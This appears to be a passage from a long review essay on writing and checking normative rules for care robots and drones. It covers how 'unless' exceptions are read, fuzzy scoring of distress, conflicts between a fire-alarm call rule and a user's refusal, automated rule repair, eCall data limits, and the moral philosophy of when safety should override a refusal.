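- if T and C1 and not C2, then O1
- if T and C1 and C2, then O2.

Mirani, Raimondi and Troquard (2024), in *Towards Efficient Norm-Aware Robots’ Decision Making Using Datalog*, give priority to the last true exception, whatever the earlier ones are:

- if T and C2, then O2
- if T and C1 and not C2, then O1
- if T and neither C1 nor C2, then O0.

The two readings can differ only when C2 is true and C1 is false. In the original curtain rule, that means the user is dressed and highly distressed. The robot then opens the curtains on either reading, so the field's standard example does not show the disagreement, though other rules do.

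| Situation | Last true exception decides | Exceptions are nested |
|---|---|---|
| The drone starts filming at 40°C with nobody nearby | Nothing required | Sound the alarm |
| A calm, dressed user asks for the curtains in another room to be opened | Keep them closed and say so | Open them |
| A dressed, highly distressed user asks a robot that must warn distressed users before opening | Warn the user and open them | Open them |

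The case of the other room comes from a longer curtain rule by Mirani and colleagues, which also forbids the robot from opening curtains in a room when the user is not there. On the nested reading, this exception would apply only to users who were both undressed and highly distressed, which is almost certainly not intended.

The rule with the warning comes from Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming to Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems*. The nested reading seems better here, since a dressed user probably needs no warning about open curtains. Casadei and colleagues are inconsistent about which reading they use. In their text, the last true exception determines the outcome, but their formula also requires every earlier exception to be true. Nicolas Troquard is an author of all three papers, so the disagreement comes from an ambiguity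 that careful people can miss, not from rival schools.

Neither reading suits every rule. A rule writer can reduce the risk by repeating the earlier condition in the later exception. For example, the exception "unless the user is undressed and highly distressed" gives the same result on both readings.

In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) propose replacing "unless" with a series of if-then-else steps. They object that treating "unless" as "or" leads to inconsistency in longer chains, because "p or q or r" is not equivalent to "(p or q) and (p or r)". Under this approach, if the user is dressed, the robot opens the curtains; if the user is not dressed and not highly distressed, it keeps them closed; otherwise it opens them.

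The objection is stronger against a bare string of "unless" clauses than against Troquard and colleagues' full translation, which states what happens when each exception is true. The new version also gives the same answers as the old one in all four combinations of dress and distress. It has to be written carefully too, because Assadi and Inverardi's general template puts the rule's original trigger in the first "if" and its exceptions in the "else" branches. Someone who copied R3 into the template literally would get "if a person is on the floor, call; else if they do not assent, do not call", and the robot would never consider assent after a fall. Their curtain example avoids this only because they rewrote its conditions.

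Whichever reading the designers choose, the robot has to work out its duties quickly. Troquard and colleagues prove that working out duties from SLEEC rules is coNP-complete in general, so no known method is fast in every case. Mirani and colleagues avoid this difficulty by separating what the robot senses from what it must do, and by leaving out time limits. Their program took about 12 seconds to handle a million users and ten million rooms, but it could not represent the clash between R2 and R3, which depends on time limits.

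### Conditions that hold by degree

A SLEEC condition has to be true or false, but conditions like "undressed" and "highly distressed" are vague. Assadi and Inverardi propose to score such conditions between 0 and 1 using fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true.

In the paper's example, the user sets 0.8 as the score at which they count as dressed, and gives a score to each kind of garment. A dress scores 1, sleepwear 0.8, trousers or a skirt 0.5, and a top 0.4. The program adds up the scores for different kinds of garment, so a top and trousers reach 0.9 and pass, while a hat and one sock reach only 0.23 and fail. The scores measure how fully dressed the user is, not how likely they are to be dressed. In winter, a user is more likely to be wearing socks than a sundress, but the sundress would make them more fully dressed.

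The method for distress has more steps:

1. The robot takes the user's age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature.
2. It works out how well each reading fits categories such as "low", "medium" and "high". A reading can partly fit two of them.
3. A table links each combination of categories to low, medium or high distress, with typical values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.
4. The robot averages these values, giving more weight to the combinations that fit the readings best. The weight of a combination is the fit of its worst-fitting reading.

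In one worked example, the distress score is 0.635. This is above the 0.6 threshold for high distress, so the robot opens the curtains even if the user is undressed.

This lets users define "dressed" for themselves, which a fixed yes-or-no measure does not. But the robot must still either open the curtains or leave them closed, and scores of 0.59 and 0.61 lead to opposite actions. Assadi and Inverardi set the threshold at 0.6 because "high" outweighs "medium" above that point on their graph, but the graph's shape does not show that a person's distress outweighs their privacy at 0.6.

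The inputs are also doubtful. For a 40-year-old, a heart rate between 90 and 153 counts as medium. Those limits match the usual target range for exercise at that age, so a frightened person lying still with a pulse of 120 would score only medium for heart rate. Assadi and Inverardi illustrate the method with calculations and report no trials with users.

Degrees would not solve the main problem with R3 either. A robot could give a hesitant "I suppose so" a score of 0.5 for assent, but silence from an unconscious person does not belong anywhere on that scale, because the person has expressed no view.

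### When silence counts as refusal

R3 treats an unconscious person like one who says no, because humanAssents is false for both. In Pollock's terms, the designers used the lack of an answer as a rebutting defeater, a reason against calling. But an unresponsive person's silence is not evidence of what they want.

Calinescu and colleagues use this flaw to illustrate over-restrictiveness. Kolyakov and colleagues define a rule set as overly restrictive if the system cannot carry out some desirable behaviour while following every rule. The designers list the behaviours that must remain possible, and the LEGOS checker looks for a way to carry out each one within the rules. Calinescu and colleagues report that the rules never allow a call to the emergency services when a person is unresponsive on the floor.

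That is slightly too strong for R3 as written, because the ban ends after four minutes. In practice the result may be no better, since R3 does not require a call even then, and a robot that calls only when required will never call.

The repair adds a measure called userResponsive, and the ban now applies only if the user is responsive and does not assent. The repaired rule, R3', also shortens the ban from four minutes to one, a separate change that addresses the timing conflict with R2.

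| State of the person on the floor | R3 | R3' |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees to a call | Call within 4 minutes | Call within 4 minutes |
| Clearly says no | No call for 4 minutes | No call for 1 minute |
| Unconscious | No call for 4 minutes | Call within 4 minutes |
| Responds, but is too confused to answer the question | No call for 4 minutes | No call for 1 minute |

The robot needs a new capability to do this. Calinescu and colleagues suggest it could ask "Are you okay?" and use deep learning to detect a response. But if the robot mistakes a voice on the television for a reply, it will again treat an unconscious person as someone who has refused. The last row of the table is a problem even when detection works perfectly, because a groan shows that a person is conscious but not that they have made a decision. This matters for ALMI's intended users, who have cognitive impairments.

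R3' also leaves a gap when a user says no and loses consciousness a minute later. The robot read both measures when it first detected the fall, so R3' does not require a call unless the robot detects the person on the floor again.

The repair can also be lost when the rule is turned into software. Calinescu and colleagues describe a guardrail for R3' that blocks the call unless the user assents or a higher-priority trigger, such as the smoke alarm, applies. This description leaves out userResponsive, so a programmer who followed it would reintroduce the flaw that the new measure was meant to remove.

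### Defeaters that create conflicts

Without its defeater, R3 would never conflict with R2, because both rules would require a call. The conflict arises only because the defeater bans the call. If the defeater merely cancelled R3's duty to call, there would be no conflict, because the robot could still obey R2.

The drone's rules can conflict in a similar way. Rule 3 forbids the drone to go home for five minutes after it sounds its alarm, in case its operators are standing in the home area. The basic response in Rule 4 is to sound the alarm, which Rule 3 allows. But suppose the drone has just sounded its alarm when the camera starts again, this time with a person nearby. The exception in Rule 4 now requires the drone to go home, and Rule 3 forbids it. The drone can obey both rules by waiting five minutes if Rule 4 allows any delay, but not if a missing time limit means "at once", as it does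 in Feng and colleagues' method.

A defeater also affects only the rule that contains it. Rule 1 for the drone requires an alarm whenever the camera starts near a person, so that the person knows about the recording. Rule 4 makes an exception for this situation because the noise would be antisocial, but Rule 1 still requires the alarm. Getir Yaman and colleagues present the two rules as different views of the same situation. A team that included both by mistake might wrongly believe it had dealt with the noise. For the same reason, adding a privacy exception to one alarm rule does not change the system's other alarm rules.

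### Exceptions that nobody wrote

Designers can repair a defeater once they know what is wrong with it, but it is harder to know whether they have thought of every defeater a rule needs. Townsend and colleagues say in their 2025 paper that their method gives no assurance of this, though it offers a way to add defeaters when reasons for them come to light. Calinescu and colleagues cite Alan Turing's remark that nobody can write rules for what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance. They list when a set of rules and defeaters is "sufficient" among the field's open problems, and call for formal criteria for when to stop adding more.

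The automated checker LEGOS-SLEEC can find over-restrictive rules. It can also find insufficient rules, which permit some undesirable behaviour even when the system obeys them all, but only if people have described that behaviour first. It could expose the flaw in R3 only because somebody had recognised that an unresponsive person must be able to get help.

Checking every case by hand is not realistic. Twenty true-or-false measures allow more than a million combinations, and the order and timing of events add many more. Some relevant facts will also have no measure. If the robot cannot detect that its user has taken an overdose, for example, no one can write an "unless" clause for it.

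Some exceptions will always be missing, so a rule's default response matters a great deal, because the robot will follow it when no exception applies. R3's default is to call, so an unforeseen problem after a fall will usually lead to a call. The medicine rule's default is to respect the user's refusal. If an unusual condition makes a normally optional medicine essential for the user, and nobody has told the robot, it will keep accepting the user's refusals until there have been enough for it to report.

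## Can the rules be rewritten so that neither has to yield?

Designers who find a conflict before deployment can often change the rules so that it no longer arises. Some changes let the robot serve both interests, while others only determine in advance which interest gives way. A checking tool reports "no conflict" in either case, so designers have to examine how each change affects the people the rules protect.

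### The repairs open to designers

Software engineers were working on this problem long before anyone wrote rules for care robots. In *Managing conflicts in goal-driven requirements engineering*, van Lamsweerde, Darimont and Letier (1998) studied a weak form of conflict called a divergence, in which two goals are compatible except under particular circumstances, known as a boundary condition. For R2 and R3, one boundary condition is a refused call followed within two minutes by a smoke alarm. Van Lamsweerde and his colleagues proposed resolving divergences by adding new goals or rewriting the existing ones.

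*ACoRe* (Carvalho, Degiovanni and colleagues, 2023) formally defines a boundary condition as one under which the goals cannot all hold, but dropping any one of them makes the rest achievable again. (The definition also excludes a condition that merely restates that the goals fail.) Changing either rule may therefore be enough to remove a conflict, but the conflict does not show which rule ought to change.

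Their example is a pump in a mine. One goal requires the pump to be off when there is methane, because switching it on could cause an explosion. Another requires it to be on when the water is high, because the mine could otherwise flood. If both dangers occur together, the controller cannot meet both goals. Engineers had already proposed two repairs that remove the conflict. The first switches the pump on for high water only if there is no methane, which accepts the risk of a flood. The second switches it off for methane only if the water is not high, which accepts the risk of an explosion.

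ALMI's designers have a wider choice:

| Repair | Example for R2 and R3 | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Change a time limit | Shorten the ban on calling, or allow more time for the call after a smoke alarm | A refusal protects the user for less time, or help arrives later in a fire |
| Narrow a trigger | Apply R2 only if the robot's camera also shows smoke | The robot may not call about a fire in another room |
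| Add an exception | Lift R3's ban during a smoke alarm | The refusal gives way whenever the alarm sounds |
| Add a capability | Let the robot detect whether the user is able to respond | The robot needs new equipment or software, which can make mistakes |
| Assign the action to someone else | Connect the smoke detector directly to an alarm centre | Strangers may still come to the door |
| Split an action in two | Separate calls to the fire service from calls for medical help | The fire service may not learn that somebody is on the floor |

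If the smoke detector contacts the alarm centre, R2 no longer has to apply to the robot, and the robot can obey R3. Reassigning an action like this is a normal part of requirements engineering, in which engineers have to decide how to divide responsibilities among software, people and devices (Van Lamsweerde, 2001).

Splitting the action into two events comes closest to a repair where neither rule yields. R2, which concerns a fire, and R3, which concerns a fall, both use the event CallEmergencySupport. A user who says "don't call anyone, I'm fine" has refused help with the fall and has probably expressed no view about a fire. With separate events, R2 would require a call to the fire service and R3 would forbid a call for medical help, so the robot could obey both. The designers would still have to decide whether the fire call may mention the fall, because firefighters need to know if someone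 inside cannot get up.

Sometimes the rules are right and the robot's design should change. *Automated Repair of Requirements for Cyber-Physical Systems in Simulink Requirements Tables* (2026) leaves this choice to engineers, noting that they commonly modify the system but may instead revise a requirement if new evidence shows that it no longer describes what they intend. Calinescu and colleagues describe an ALMI design in which the robot continues to fetch ingredients after the user falls and calls for help after five minutes, although the user agrees to the call and R3 allows only four. Extending the deadline to five minutes would remove the violation, but it would make an injured person wait while the robot continued a cooking task. Calinescu and colleagues expect the engineers to change the design.

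If a rule set has several conflicts, *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* recommends starting with the vacuous ones. These arise every time the affected rule applies, so one repair may remove many reported problems.

### Cutting the ban to one minute

Calinescu and colleagues' repaired rule, R3', forbids a call for one minute instead of four. This removes the conflict if the robot detects the fall once and the smoke alarm sounds afterwards. The earlier formula gives a conflict when the alarm sounds between 0 and P − D minutes after the fall. P − D is now −1, so no such time exists. Even if the two events happen together, the ban ends after minute 1 and the robot can call before the deadline at minute 2. Any ban shorter than two minutes would remove this conflict. A one-minute ban also limits how long the robot may have to wait while the alarm sounds.

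The reverse order still causes trouble, as one can deduce from R2 and R3' as written:

1. At minute 0 the smoke alarm goes off, so the robot must call by minute 2.
2. At minute 1.5 the robot has not yet called. The user falls and refuses a call.
3. R3' now forbids a call until minute 2.5, which is half a minute after R2's deadline.

More generally, if the fall comes f minutes after the smoke alarm and the robot has not called, the rules conflict when f + P is at least D. With a four-minute ban, any fall in the two minutes after the alarm caused a conflict, whereas with a one-minute ban, only a fall in the second of those minutes does. A shorter ban would reduce this period further, but however short the ban, a fall just before the deadline would cause a conflict. Reducing R2's deadline to one minute would not solve the problem either, because the rules would then conflict again whenever the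 fall and the alarm happened together.

The robot can avoid the conflict only by calling before the fall. A well-designed robot would do this anyway, since nobody has refused a call yet. But R2 allows a two-minute delay, and a robot that finishes another task first may use most of it.

Another gap remains because repeated detections can still extend the ban. If the robot detects the user on the floor every 50 seconds and the user keeps refusing, it may have no permitted time to call after a smoke alarm, even though the fall came first.

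A smoke exception in R3' would close both gaps. The designers could add a measure called smokeEmergency, which becomes true when the alarm sounds and stays true until the robot has called. Adding "unless smokeEmergency" to the end of R3' would then cancel the rule for any fall detected during that time. In the example above, the fall at minute 1.5 would not start a ban, and the robot could call by minute 2. Repeated detections would not start new bans. The measure must stay true even if the alarm stops, because R2 still requires the call.

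The shorter ban is still needed alongside the exception. The robot reads its measures when it detects the fall, so the exception cannot lift a ban that began before the smoke alarm. But the shorter ban will end within a minute of the alarm, leaving the robot at least another minute to call. With both changes, the robot can obey both rules whether the fall or the alarm comes first.

The guardrail that Calinescu and colleagues describe already makes an exception for a smoke alarm, but R3' does not. The robot might therefore call correctly when running, even though a check of the written rules would still find a conflict. Adding the exception to R3' would let the checker account for it and show carers and users that smoke overrides a refusal.

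The smoke exception weakens the user's refusal only when the smoke alarm has sounded. The shorter ban weakens every refusal, because even on an ordinary day R3' forbids the robot to call for only one minute after the user says no. The designers could restore some of the lost protection by having the robot ask again before each minute ends and renew the ban if the user still refuses, though the user would have to put up with being asked repeatedly. The smoke exception would stop the renewals in a fire.

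### How the N-Check teams fixed their rules

Feng and colleagues recorded how the rule writers in their nine projects repaired the problems N-Check found. Of the 87 changes, 52 (60%) added a rule, 20 (23%) refined one, 9 (10%) removed one and 6 (7%) merged rules.

These figures cover repairs for insufficiency as well as for conflicts. The rule writers accepted 20 situational conflicts and 38 cases of insufficiency, in which the existing rules allow something undesirable and the natural fix is to add a rule forbidding it. One project, AutoCar, also accounted for 20 of the 52 additions. Without it, additions would make up about half of the changes.

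Feng and colleagues mention merging and refining rules and definitions to resolve situational conflicts. The SafeSCAD team, which had the most conflicts, did both, refining nine rules and merging four, and also added six. The ALMI team, which had three conflicts and one insufficiency, instead added four rules, deleted one and refined none.

Seven of the nine teams also had to define new events or measures, 15 in all. A new measure is easy to write down, but the system then needs a way to obtain it. Deletion was rare, which is encouraging, because deleting a rule easily removes a conflict but leaves whoever the rule protected without that protection. One of SafeSCAD's problems was too complex to resolve in the session. The rule writers asked for a method of resolving problems and for suggested repairs.

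### Repairs proposed by software

SLEEC-LLM, a tool built by Kleijwegt and colleagues, can suggest adding, combining, removing or modifying rules. In a small trial, two groups submitted their rules to the checker four and six times with the language model, compared with six and eight times without it.

Carvalho and colleagues use a search instead. Their program, ACoRe, takes a set of goals written in temporal logic (a notation for statements about what happens over time), together with known conflicts. It makes small changes to the goals, for example by replacing "eventually" with "always", removing a condition or inserting part of one goal into another. It then scores each candidate on four points:

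- whether the new goals are consistent with each other and with known facts about the setting
- how many of the known conflicts they resolve
- how close their wording is to the original
- how much of the originally permitted behaviour they preserve.

The program keeps the candidates that no other candidate beats overall, and an engineer chooses among them. In tests on 25 specifications, its two genetic search methods, which combine and alter promising candidates, found at least one repair for every specification. The engineer typically had one to eight options to read. Eight of the specifications had a published human repair, and ACoRe found an equivalent or more general one for three of them. A random search matched two of those three, so the scoring improved this result only slightly.

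ACoRe can produce both repairs for the mine pump, but none of its four scores measures whether a flood is worse than an explosion. The same problem would arise with R2 and R3. Either cutting the ban from four minutes to one or extending the smoke deadline from two minutes to five would change only one number and remove the conflict when the fall comes first, but the second repair could leave someone in a burning home for three more minutes. Staying close to the original makes sense only if it was nearly right, which Carvalho and colleagues assume. R3 was not nearly right, because it treated an unconscious person as someone who had refused.

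Silva Junior and colleagues treat safety and certification as "hard" constraints that nobody may negotiate, and autonomy, privacy and fairness as "soft" values that allow controlled compromises. Under that scheme, designers would nearly always repair R3 and leave R2 alone. This makes repairs simpler, but it settles much of the dispute before anyone has assessed how likely or serious the danger is.

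### An alarm that reveals less

Sometimes an alarm conflicts with privacy only because it sends more information than rescuers need, or because the system gathers information all day in case of an emergency. Designers can then keep the alarm and remove the excess. The European Union did this with eCall, which automatically phones the emergency number 112 after a serious road accident. *Regulation (EU) 2015/758* has required eCall in new types of cars and light vans since 31 March 2018, with a few exemptions.

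Sensors in the vehicle start the call when they detect a severe accident, or people can start it by hand. The system opens a voice line to the emergency operator and sends a short message called the minimum set of data, which the European Commission describes as containing the vehicle's location "and other relevant data". A European standard defines the message's contents, and the regulation forbids eCall from sending anything else.

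A device that can report a car's position could also let someone track the driver. The regulation therefore forbids eCall from tracking the car constantly when there is no emergency, and requires it to delete data from its memory continuously. The system may keep only the vehicle's last three locations, and only as far as it needs them to establish where the vehicle is and which way it was travelling. Nobody outside the system may access this data before a call begins. Once a call begins, the people handling the emergency may use the data only for that purpose and must delete it when they no longer need it.

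Drivers may also choose a similar emergency service from a private company. The regulation requires manufacturers to prevent any exchange of personal data between that service and the 112 system. If a driver refuses to let the company process their data, the 112 system must work as well as before, so drivers do not have to accept commercial data collection to get emergency help.

These limits work because rescuers need to know where a car is after a crash, while a driver's privacy depends mostly on what happens the rest of the time. Nobody has to rank safety and privacy one above the other. Some intrusion remains, since the voice line may let an operator hear whoever is in the car. The rules on triggering also make no provision for an occupant who does not want an automatic call. eCall protects information about the driver but has no equivalent of R3.

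Designers could apply the same approach to the firefighting drone, which reports a fire by sending video. A first report might need only a location and a temperature, with video available if the operators ask for it. A care robot could report a smoke alarm and the address without sending anything from its camera. Both reports would give rescuers less information, so the designers would have to ask the rescuers which details they need.

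### Detecting a fall without video

Designers can also reduce what a system collects. Infrared motion sensors, radar and floor vibration sensors can detect signs of a fall without filming anyone, which is especially useful in a bathroom.

Less information can also lead to more mistakes. A motion sensor may register that someone entered the bathroom and stopped moving, but it cannot tell a fall from a long bath. A false alarm may bring a stranger to the door, which some users would find more intrusive than a camera whose pictures never leave the robot. A missed fall may leave someone on the floor for hours. A single accuracy percentage combines these two kinds of error, so designers comparing a sensor with a camera need to know what share of real falls each one misses and how many false alarms each causes in a month of ordinary use.

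A rule like R3' is also hard to apply in a home with only motion sensors, because the system cannot ask the occupant anything or hear a refusal. Leaving out the microphone protects private conversations but takes away the user's chance to stop an alarm. One compromise, similar to eCall, is to keep the microphone off until another sensor detects a possible fall. The system could then ask whether the person wants help, listen for a short time and switch the microphone off again.

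### When the alarm itself is the intrusion

None of this helps a person who objects to anyone being told at all. In Silva Junior and colleagues' example, a patient refuses to involve anyone else despite a high health risk. The body sensor network could leave out the readings, the location and the diagnosis and tell a caregiver only to check on the patient, but that message would still involve someone else against the patient's wishes.

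Changing the time limits does not help either. A system that waits for a ban to expire and then calls still overrides the patient's refusal, just a few minutes later. Asking again is worthwhile because the patient may change their mind, but if they still refuse, the system must either send the alert or withhold it.

Calinescu and colleagues advise stopping the project if the team cannot find a stable combination of rules and capabilities, if stakeholders cannot agree on the requirements, or if removing the objectionable capabilities makes the system useless. They call cancellation a positive outcome because it prevents the release of a system that could violate human norms. But cancellation may also leave the user without help that would have been acceptable on most days. If the team goes ahead, it has to decide when a refusal should stop an alarm.

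## On what grounds should one requirement yield?

A woman who lives alone in a flat falls in her kitchen. Her hip hurts, she knows it may be broken, and she is thinking clearly. Her care robot offers to call for help, and she says no. Now suppose a pan on the stove has also caught fire, smoke is spreading towards the neighbours' flats, and she still says no. Many people would hesitate to override her refusal in the first case, but few would in the second. Moral philosophers have proposed several explanations for the difference.

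### Duties that can give way

The philosopher W. D. Ross (1930) held in *What Makes Right Acts Right?* that most duties are prima facie, meaning that people ought to carry them out unless another moral consideration outweighs them. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose has a prima facie duty to turn up. They should break the promise if staying away would let them prevent a serious accident, although the promise still counts for something.

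Ross listed duties to keep promises, make up for past wrongs, return favours, distribute happiness justly, help others, improve oneself and avoid injuring people. He did not claim the list was complete. It doesn't name privacy or autonomy, but both fit within it, because exposing people against their will can injure them, and a company that sells a robot as respecting refusals has made a promise. These duties belong to the people who design and run the robot. Townsend and colleagues stress in their 2025 paper that the robot carries out a moral choice made by people.

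After the fall, a call would help the woman, but it would break the company's promise and bring strangers into her home. Ross thought the duty not to injure people is generally stricter than the duty to help them. He also thought keeping a promise normally comes before doing good, unless the good is very great and the promise comparatively trivial. These views favour respecting her refusal, but the worse her injury may be, the weaker the case for doing so. In the fire, a call could save several lives, so the robot should make it.

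Ross was arguing against two simpler theories. On his account, Immanuel Kant allowed no exception to a promise, even to relieve distress, so a company that had promised silence would have to keep its word even during a fire. G. E. Moore and Hastings Rashdall recognised only one duty, to produce the most good. Their theory supports a call in the fire, but also after the fall whenever the likely benefit exceeds the upset. Ross objected that such a theory leaves out the special claims people have on each other, such as those created by a promise.

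Ross's theory lacks a method for ranking duties. He compared the final decision to judging a poem, which may be beautiful in some respects and not in others, and whose overall merit nobody can work out from its parts. People can only study the situation and form an opinion, which may be wrong. A carer in the room can do this, but a robot's designers have to form their opinion months earlier and write it down as a rule.

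### Whether every conflict has an answer

Ross assumed that moral theory should resolve every conflict. Some later philosophers disagree, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* describes the debate. A genuine dilemma is a conflict between two duties in which neither overrides the other. In Plato's example, a man has borrowed a weapon from a friend who has since lost his mind. He ought to return it, but protecting people from harm clearly matters more, so this is not a genuine dilemma. The fire is similar. The fall is more like Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student in wartime who must choose between joining the fight against the Germans and staying with his mother, who depends on him.

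One argument against genuine dilemmas uses two widely accepted principles. The first is that if people ought to do each of two things, they ought to do both. The second is that if people ought to do something, they can do it. In a dilemma, these principles imply that a person can do both things, which is impossible. So either there are no dilemmas or one of the principles is false. Bernard Williams rejected the first principle, and other defenders of dilemmas have rejected the second.

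R2 and R3 create a more direct problem, because in the fire they require and forbid the same call. Even most philosophers who believe moral dilemmas exist accept the basic principle that no act can be both obligatory and forbidden. If that principle is right, at least one of the rules cannot state what the robot's owners ought, all things considered, to have it do.

One duty may be stronger than another even when we can't tell which. If two duties really are equal, philosophers who deny that genuine moral dilemmas exist say that a person has to fulfil one or the other, as when a rescuer can save only one of two drowning people. Designers in that position could choose either rule on practical grounds, such as which one users will find easier to predict.

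Some who deny that moral dilemmas exist make an exception for those a person causes, for example by making two promises they know conflict. A company does something similar if it promises users that refusing a call will stop it and promises their relatives that every fall will trigger one. It can't then claim that the conflict was unavoidable.

### What the losing duty leaves behind

Suppose the robot calls the fire brigade despite the woman's refusal, and everyone later agrees that this was right. Williams argues that a duty keeps some force even when a person rightly acts against it. On this view, Sartre's student should feel guilty whether he leaves his mother or stays. Philosophers who believe that genuine moral dilemmas exist add that guilt is appropriate only for someone who has done wrong, and conclude that the student does wrong either way.

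Critics reply that the right feeling may be regret, which does not require wrongdoing. An army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic will intensely regret causing the pain, but has done the right thing.

Designers do not have to settle this dispute, because people can owe something even when they have done no wrong. In one of Ross's cases, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, a person who breaks a minor promise to help someone in need should still make it up to the person they let down. On the same reasoning, the people responsible for the robot owe the woman at least three things after the fire:

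- an explanation, preferably as the robot makes the call, of whom it is contacting and why
- an apology from the care provider for the intrusion and for any damage, such as a broken door
- the deletion of any recordings that nobody needs once the emergency is over, apart from what she or an investigator needs to check what happened.

Her refusal of medical help also still applies. If the robot tells the firefighters that she is on the floor, it can add that she does not want treatment for her hip.

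If the robot obeys her refusal and makes no call after the fall, it still has a duty to help her. It can bring her a phone and a blanket and ask again later.

An apology does not make the next override acceptable. If a care provider has to apologise every week for calls that a user refused, it should change the rule.

### Harm to oneself and harm to others

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill gave a clearer reason for treating the two cases differently. He argued that the only good reason to use power over competent adults against their will is to prevent harm to others, and that their own good is a reason to argue or plead with them but not to force them.

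After the fall, the robot may explain why a broken hip is dangerous, ask again and offer to ring a friend instead, but it should not call for medical help against the woman's wishes. In the fire, the danger to her neighbours justifies a call, but only for help with the fire. This supports having separate rules for calling the fire service and calling for medical help, since her neighbours' safety does not depend on whether a doctor examines her hip.

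The principle is harder to apply if she lives in an isolated house and the fire threatens nobody else. Mill argued that a bystander may pull back a man about to cross a bridge he does not know is unsafe, if there is no time to warn him, because the man does not want to fall into the river. Similarly, if the woman has not noticed the smoke, the robot's call does not override any decision she has made about it. If she knows about the fire and still refuses the call, Mill's principle alone does not justify making it. Few designers would accept that conclusion, and they could reply that a fire rarely endangers only one person, since firefighters may have to enter the house later, when the fire is worse.

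Another difficulty is that almost any harm to one person affects others. If the woman lies on the floor all night, her family will suffer and a hospital may have to treat a worse injury. Zhong and Schmiedel note that nursing home staff who have to search for a missing resident have less time for everyone else. If every effect like this counted as harm to others, Mill's principle would protect almost no refusals. It is useful only if "harm to others" means something direct and serious, such as smoke in a neighbour's bedroom.

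Alarms can also harm other people. In *A Small Set of Ethical Challenges For Elder-care Robots*, Ramanayake and Nallur (2022) point out that an unnecessary alert may take a care worker away from a patient who needs them more.

### When a refusal counts

Mill applied the principle only to people capable of making their own decisions. The law has its own tests of that capacity, but the moral idea is that a refusal carries full weight if the person understands what they are refusing, can weigh the consequences and is not under pressure from someone else.

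An unconscious person has refused nothing, and the people who write the rule can only consider what most users would want or what this user said beforehand. A delirious person may say "no" without understanding the question, and obeying that "no" does little to respect their autonomy.

Mild cognitive impairment, which many of ALMI's intended users have, is a harder case. A woman who forgets appointments may still understand that her hip could be broken. Designers should not treat a diagnosis as proof that she cannot decide for herself. They should not treat an unwise decision as proof of this either, because the robot would then respect only the refusals its designers agreed with.

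Zhong and Schmiedel distinguish negative autonomy, which is freedom from interference, from positive autonomy, which is making informed decisions with other people's support. A robot can improve positive autonomy without reducing negative autonomy. For example, it could tell the woman that she has been on the floor for 20 minutes and ask whether she would prefer a neighbour to an ambulance. If she still refuses, her decision is better informed.

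A refusal also covers only what the person was asked about. The woman's first "no" was about her hip. It did not cover a later fire, and it may no longer cover the hip if the pain becomes much worse.

If it is unclear whether she can decide, that is some reason to call, because a death is irreversible, while people can apologise for an unwanted visit. How much doubt should be enough is a separate question.

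### The case for always putting safety first

Designers could avoid most of this weighing by always ranking safety above privacy and refusal. People must be alive to benefit from privacy, and most intrusions do less lasting harm than a serious injury. Someone who has just fallen may be embarrassed or in shock and refuse help they would welcome an hour later. A fixed ranking is also easy to test, and a company can explain it to customers in one sentence.

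Under such a ranking, the robot calls in both cases. The main objection is that calling after the fall is paternalistic, meaning it interferes with the woman's freedom for her own good. She understands the risk to her hip better than the robot does and may have good reasons for refusing, such as a bad experience in hospital.

Supporters can reply that she accepted the rule when she accepted the robot. That is a good reply if she had a real choice, but not if her children installed the robot or if she could stay at home only by agreeing to it. Even if she chose freely two years ago, she may want something different now.

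A rule that always prefers safety will also always favour more surveillance, because every period in which nobody watches a person adds a little risk. Ramanayake and Nallur describe a patient who tells a monitoring robot not to follow them into the bathroom, and another who does not consent to being filmed up close while asleep. A robot that always put safety first would go into the bathroom and move closer to the bed. They also warn that people could misuse care robots to spy on patients, or record them in vulnerable moments for amusement.

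*Older Adults Engage in Privacy Enhancing Behaviors* suggests what discomfort this would cause. Caine, Šabanović and Carter asked 18 people aged 69 to 88 to rate how comfortable they would be doing various things at home, with and without a monitoring device. With the device, comfort fell most for sex with a partner, followed by other intimate contact and showering.

The participants also prepared a surprise party for an imagined carer while a device watched them. About 67% of those with a wall camera tried to hide something, compared with 17% of those with a robot, although the robots carried cameras too. The researchers had expected the opposite. With only six people in the camera group and twelve in the robot groups, the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, people may protect themselves less from a robot than from a camera that sees just as much, so they would depend more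 on the robot's privacy rules.

Those who put safety first can reply that safety should outrank privacy only after some sign of an emergency. Ramanayake and Nallur suggest that the robot could wait outside the bathroom for as long as the patient usually takes, plus a margin, before going in to check. This is a sensible compromise, but the robot would find some accidents later than if it filmed constantly, so safety would no longer always come first.

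A fixed ranking can also put preventing a trivial harm above avoiding a grave intrusion. Townsend and colleagues point out that even preventing harm cannot always rank first, because the harm may be negligible and the violation of a person's autonomy serious. A user who skips a vitamin tablet will come to little harm in the short term, but a robot that always put safety first would still have a reason to report it, or even to keep watching the user at meals. Designers can avoid this by counting only serious harms, but then somebody has to judge which harms are serious, and the ranking was supposed to make such judgements unnecessary.

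The ranking also does not resolve conflicts between one person's safety and another's. If two patients need the only care worker on duty, putting safety first does not determine which patient the robot should call the care worker to help.

A narrower rule avoids these objections. A serious danger should override a refusal when it threatens other people or someone who cannot decide for themselves. When it threatens only a person who can decide, the refusal should normally hold.

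### Factors that do not simply add up

The narrower rule still depends on words like "serious" and "normally". Townsend and colleagues list what people should consider when they trade one interest off against another:

- how important each interest and each option is
- how much each option would gain or lose
- how severe the consequences of not choosing an option would be
- how certain the assumptions are, and how likely each outcome is.

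These factors give different results for the woman's two emergencies.

| Factor | Fall with a clear refusal | Fire that threatens the neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of the interests | Her health, against control over her own body and home | Several people's lives, against the same control |
| Gains and losses from a call | Possibly earlier treatment, but strangers enter against her wishes | Possibly everyone's survival, but strangers enter against her wishes |
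| Worst result of not calling | A serious injury goes untreated, at her own risk | People die who never accepted the risk |
| Certainty | The robot cannot see a fracture, and she can feel her hip | The pan is visibly on fire |

In the same paper's medicine robot example, the outcome can depend on a single fact, which is the medicine the user refuses. Respecting a refusal of insulin may seriously damage the health of a user with diabetes, whereas respecting a refusal of a vitamin will not.

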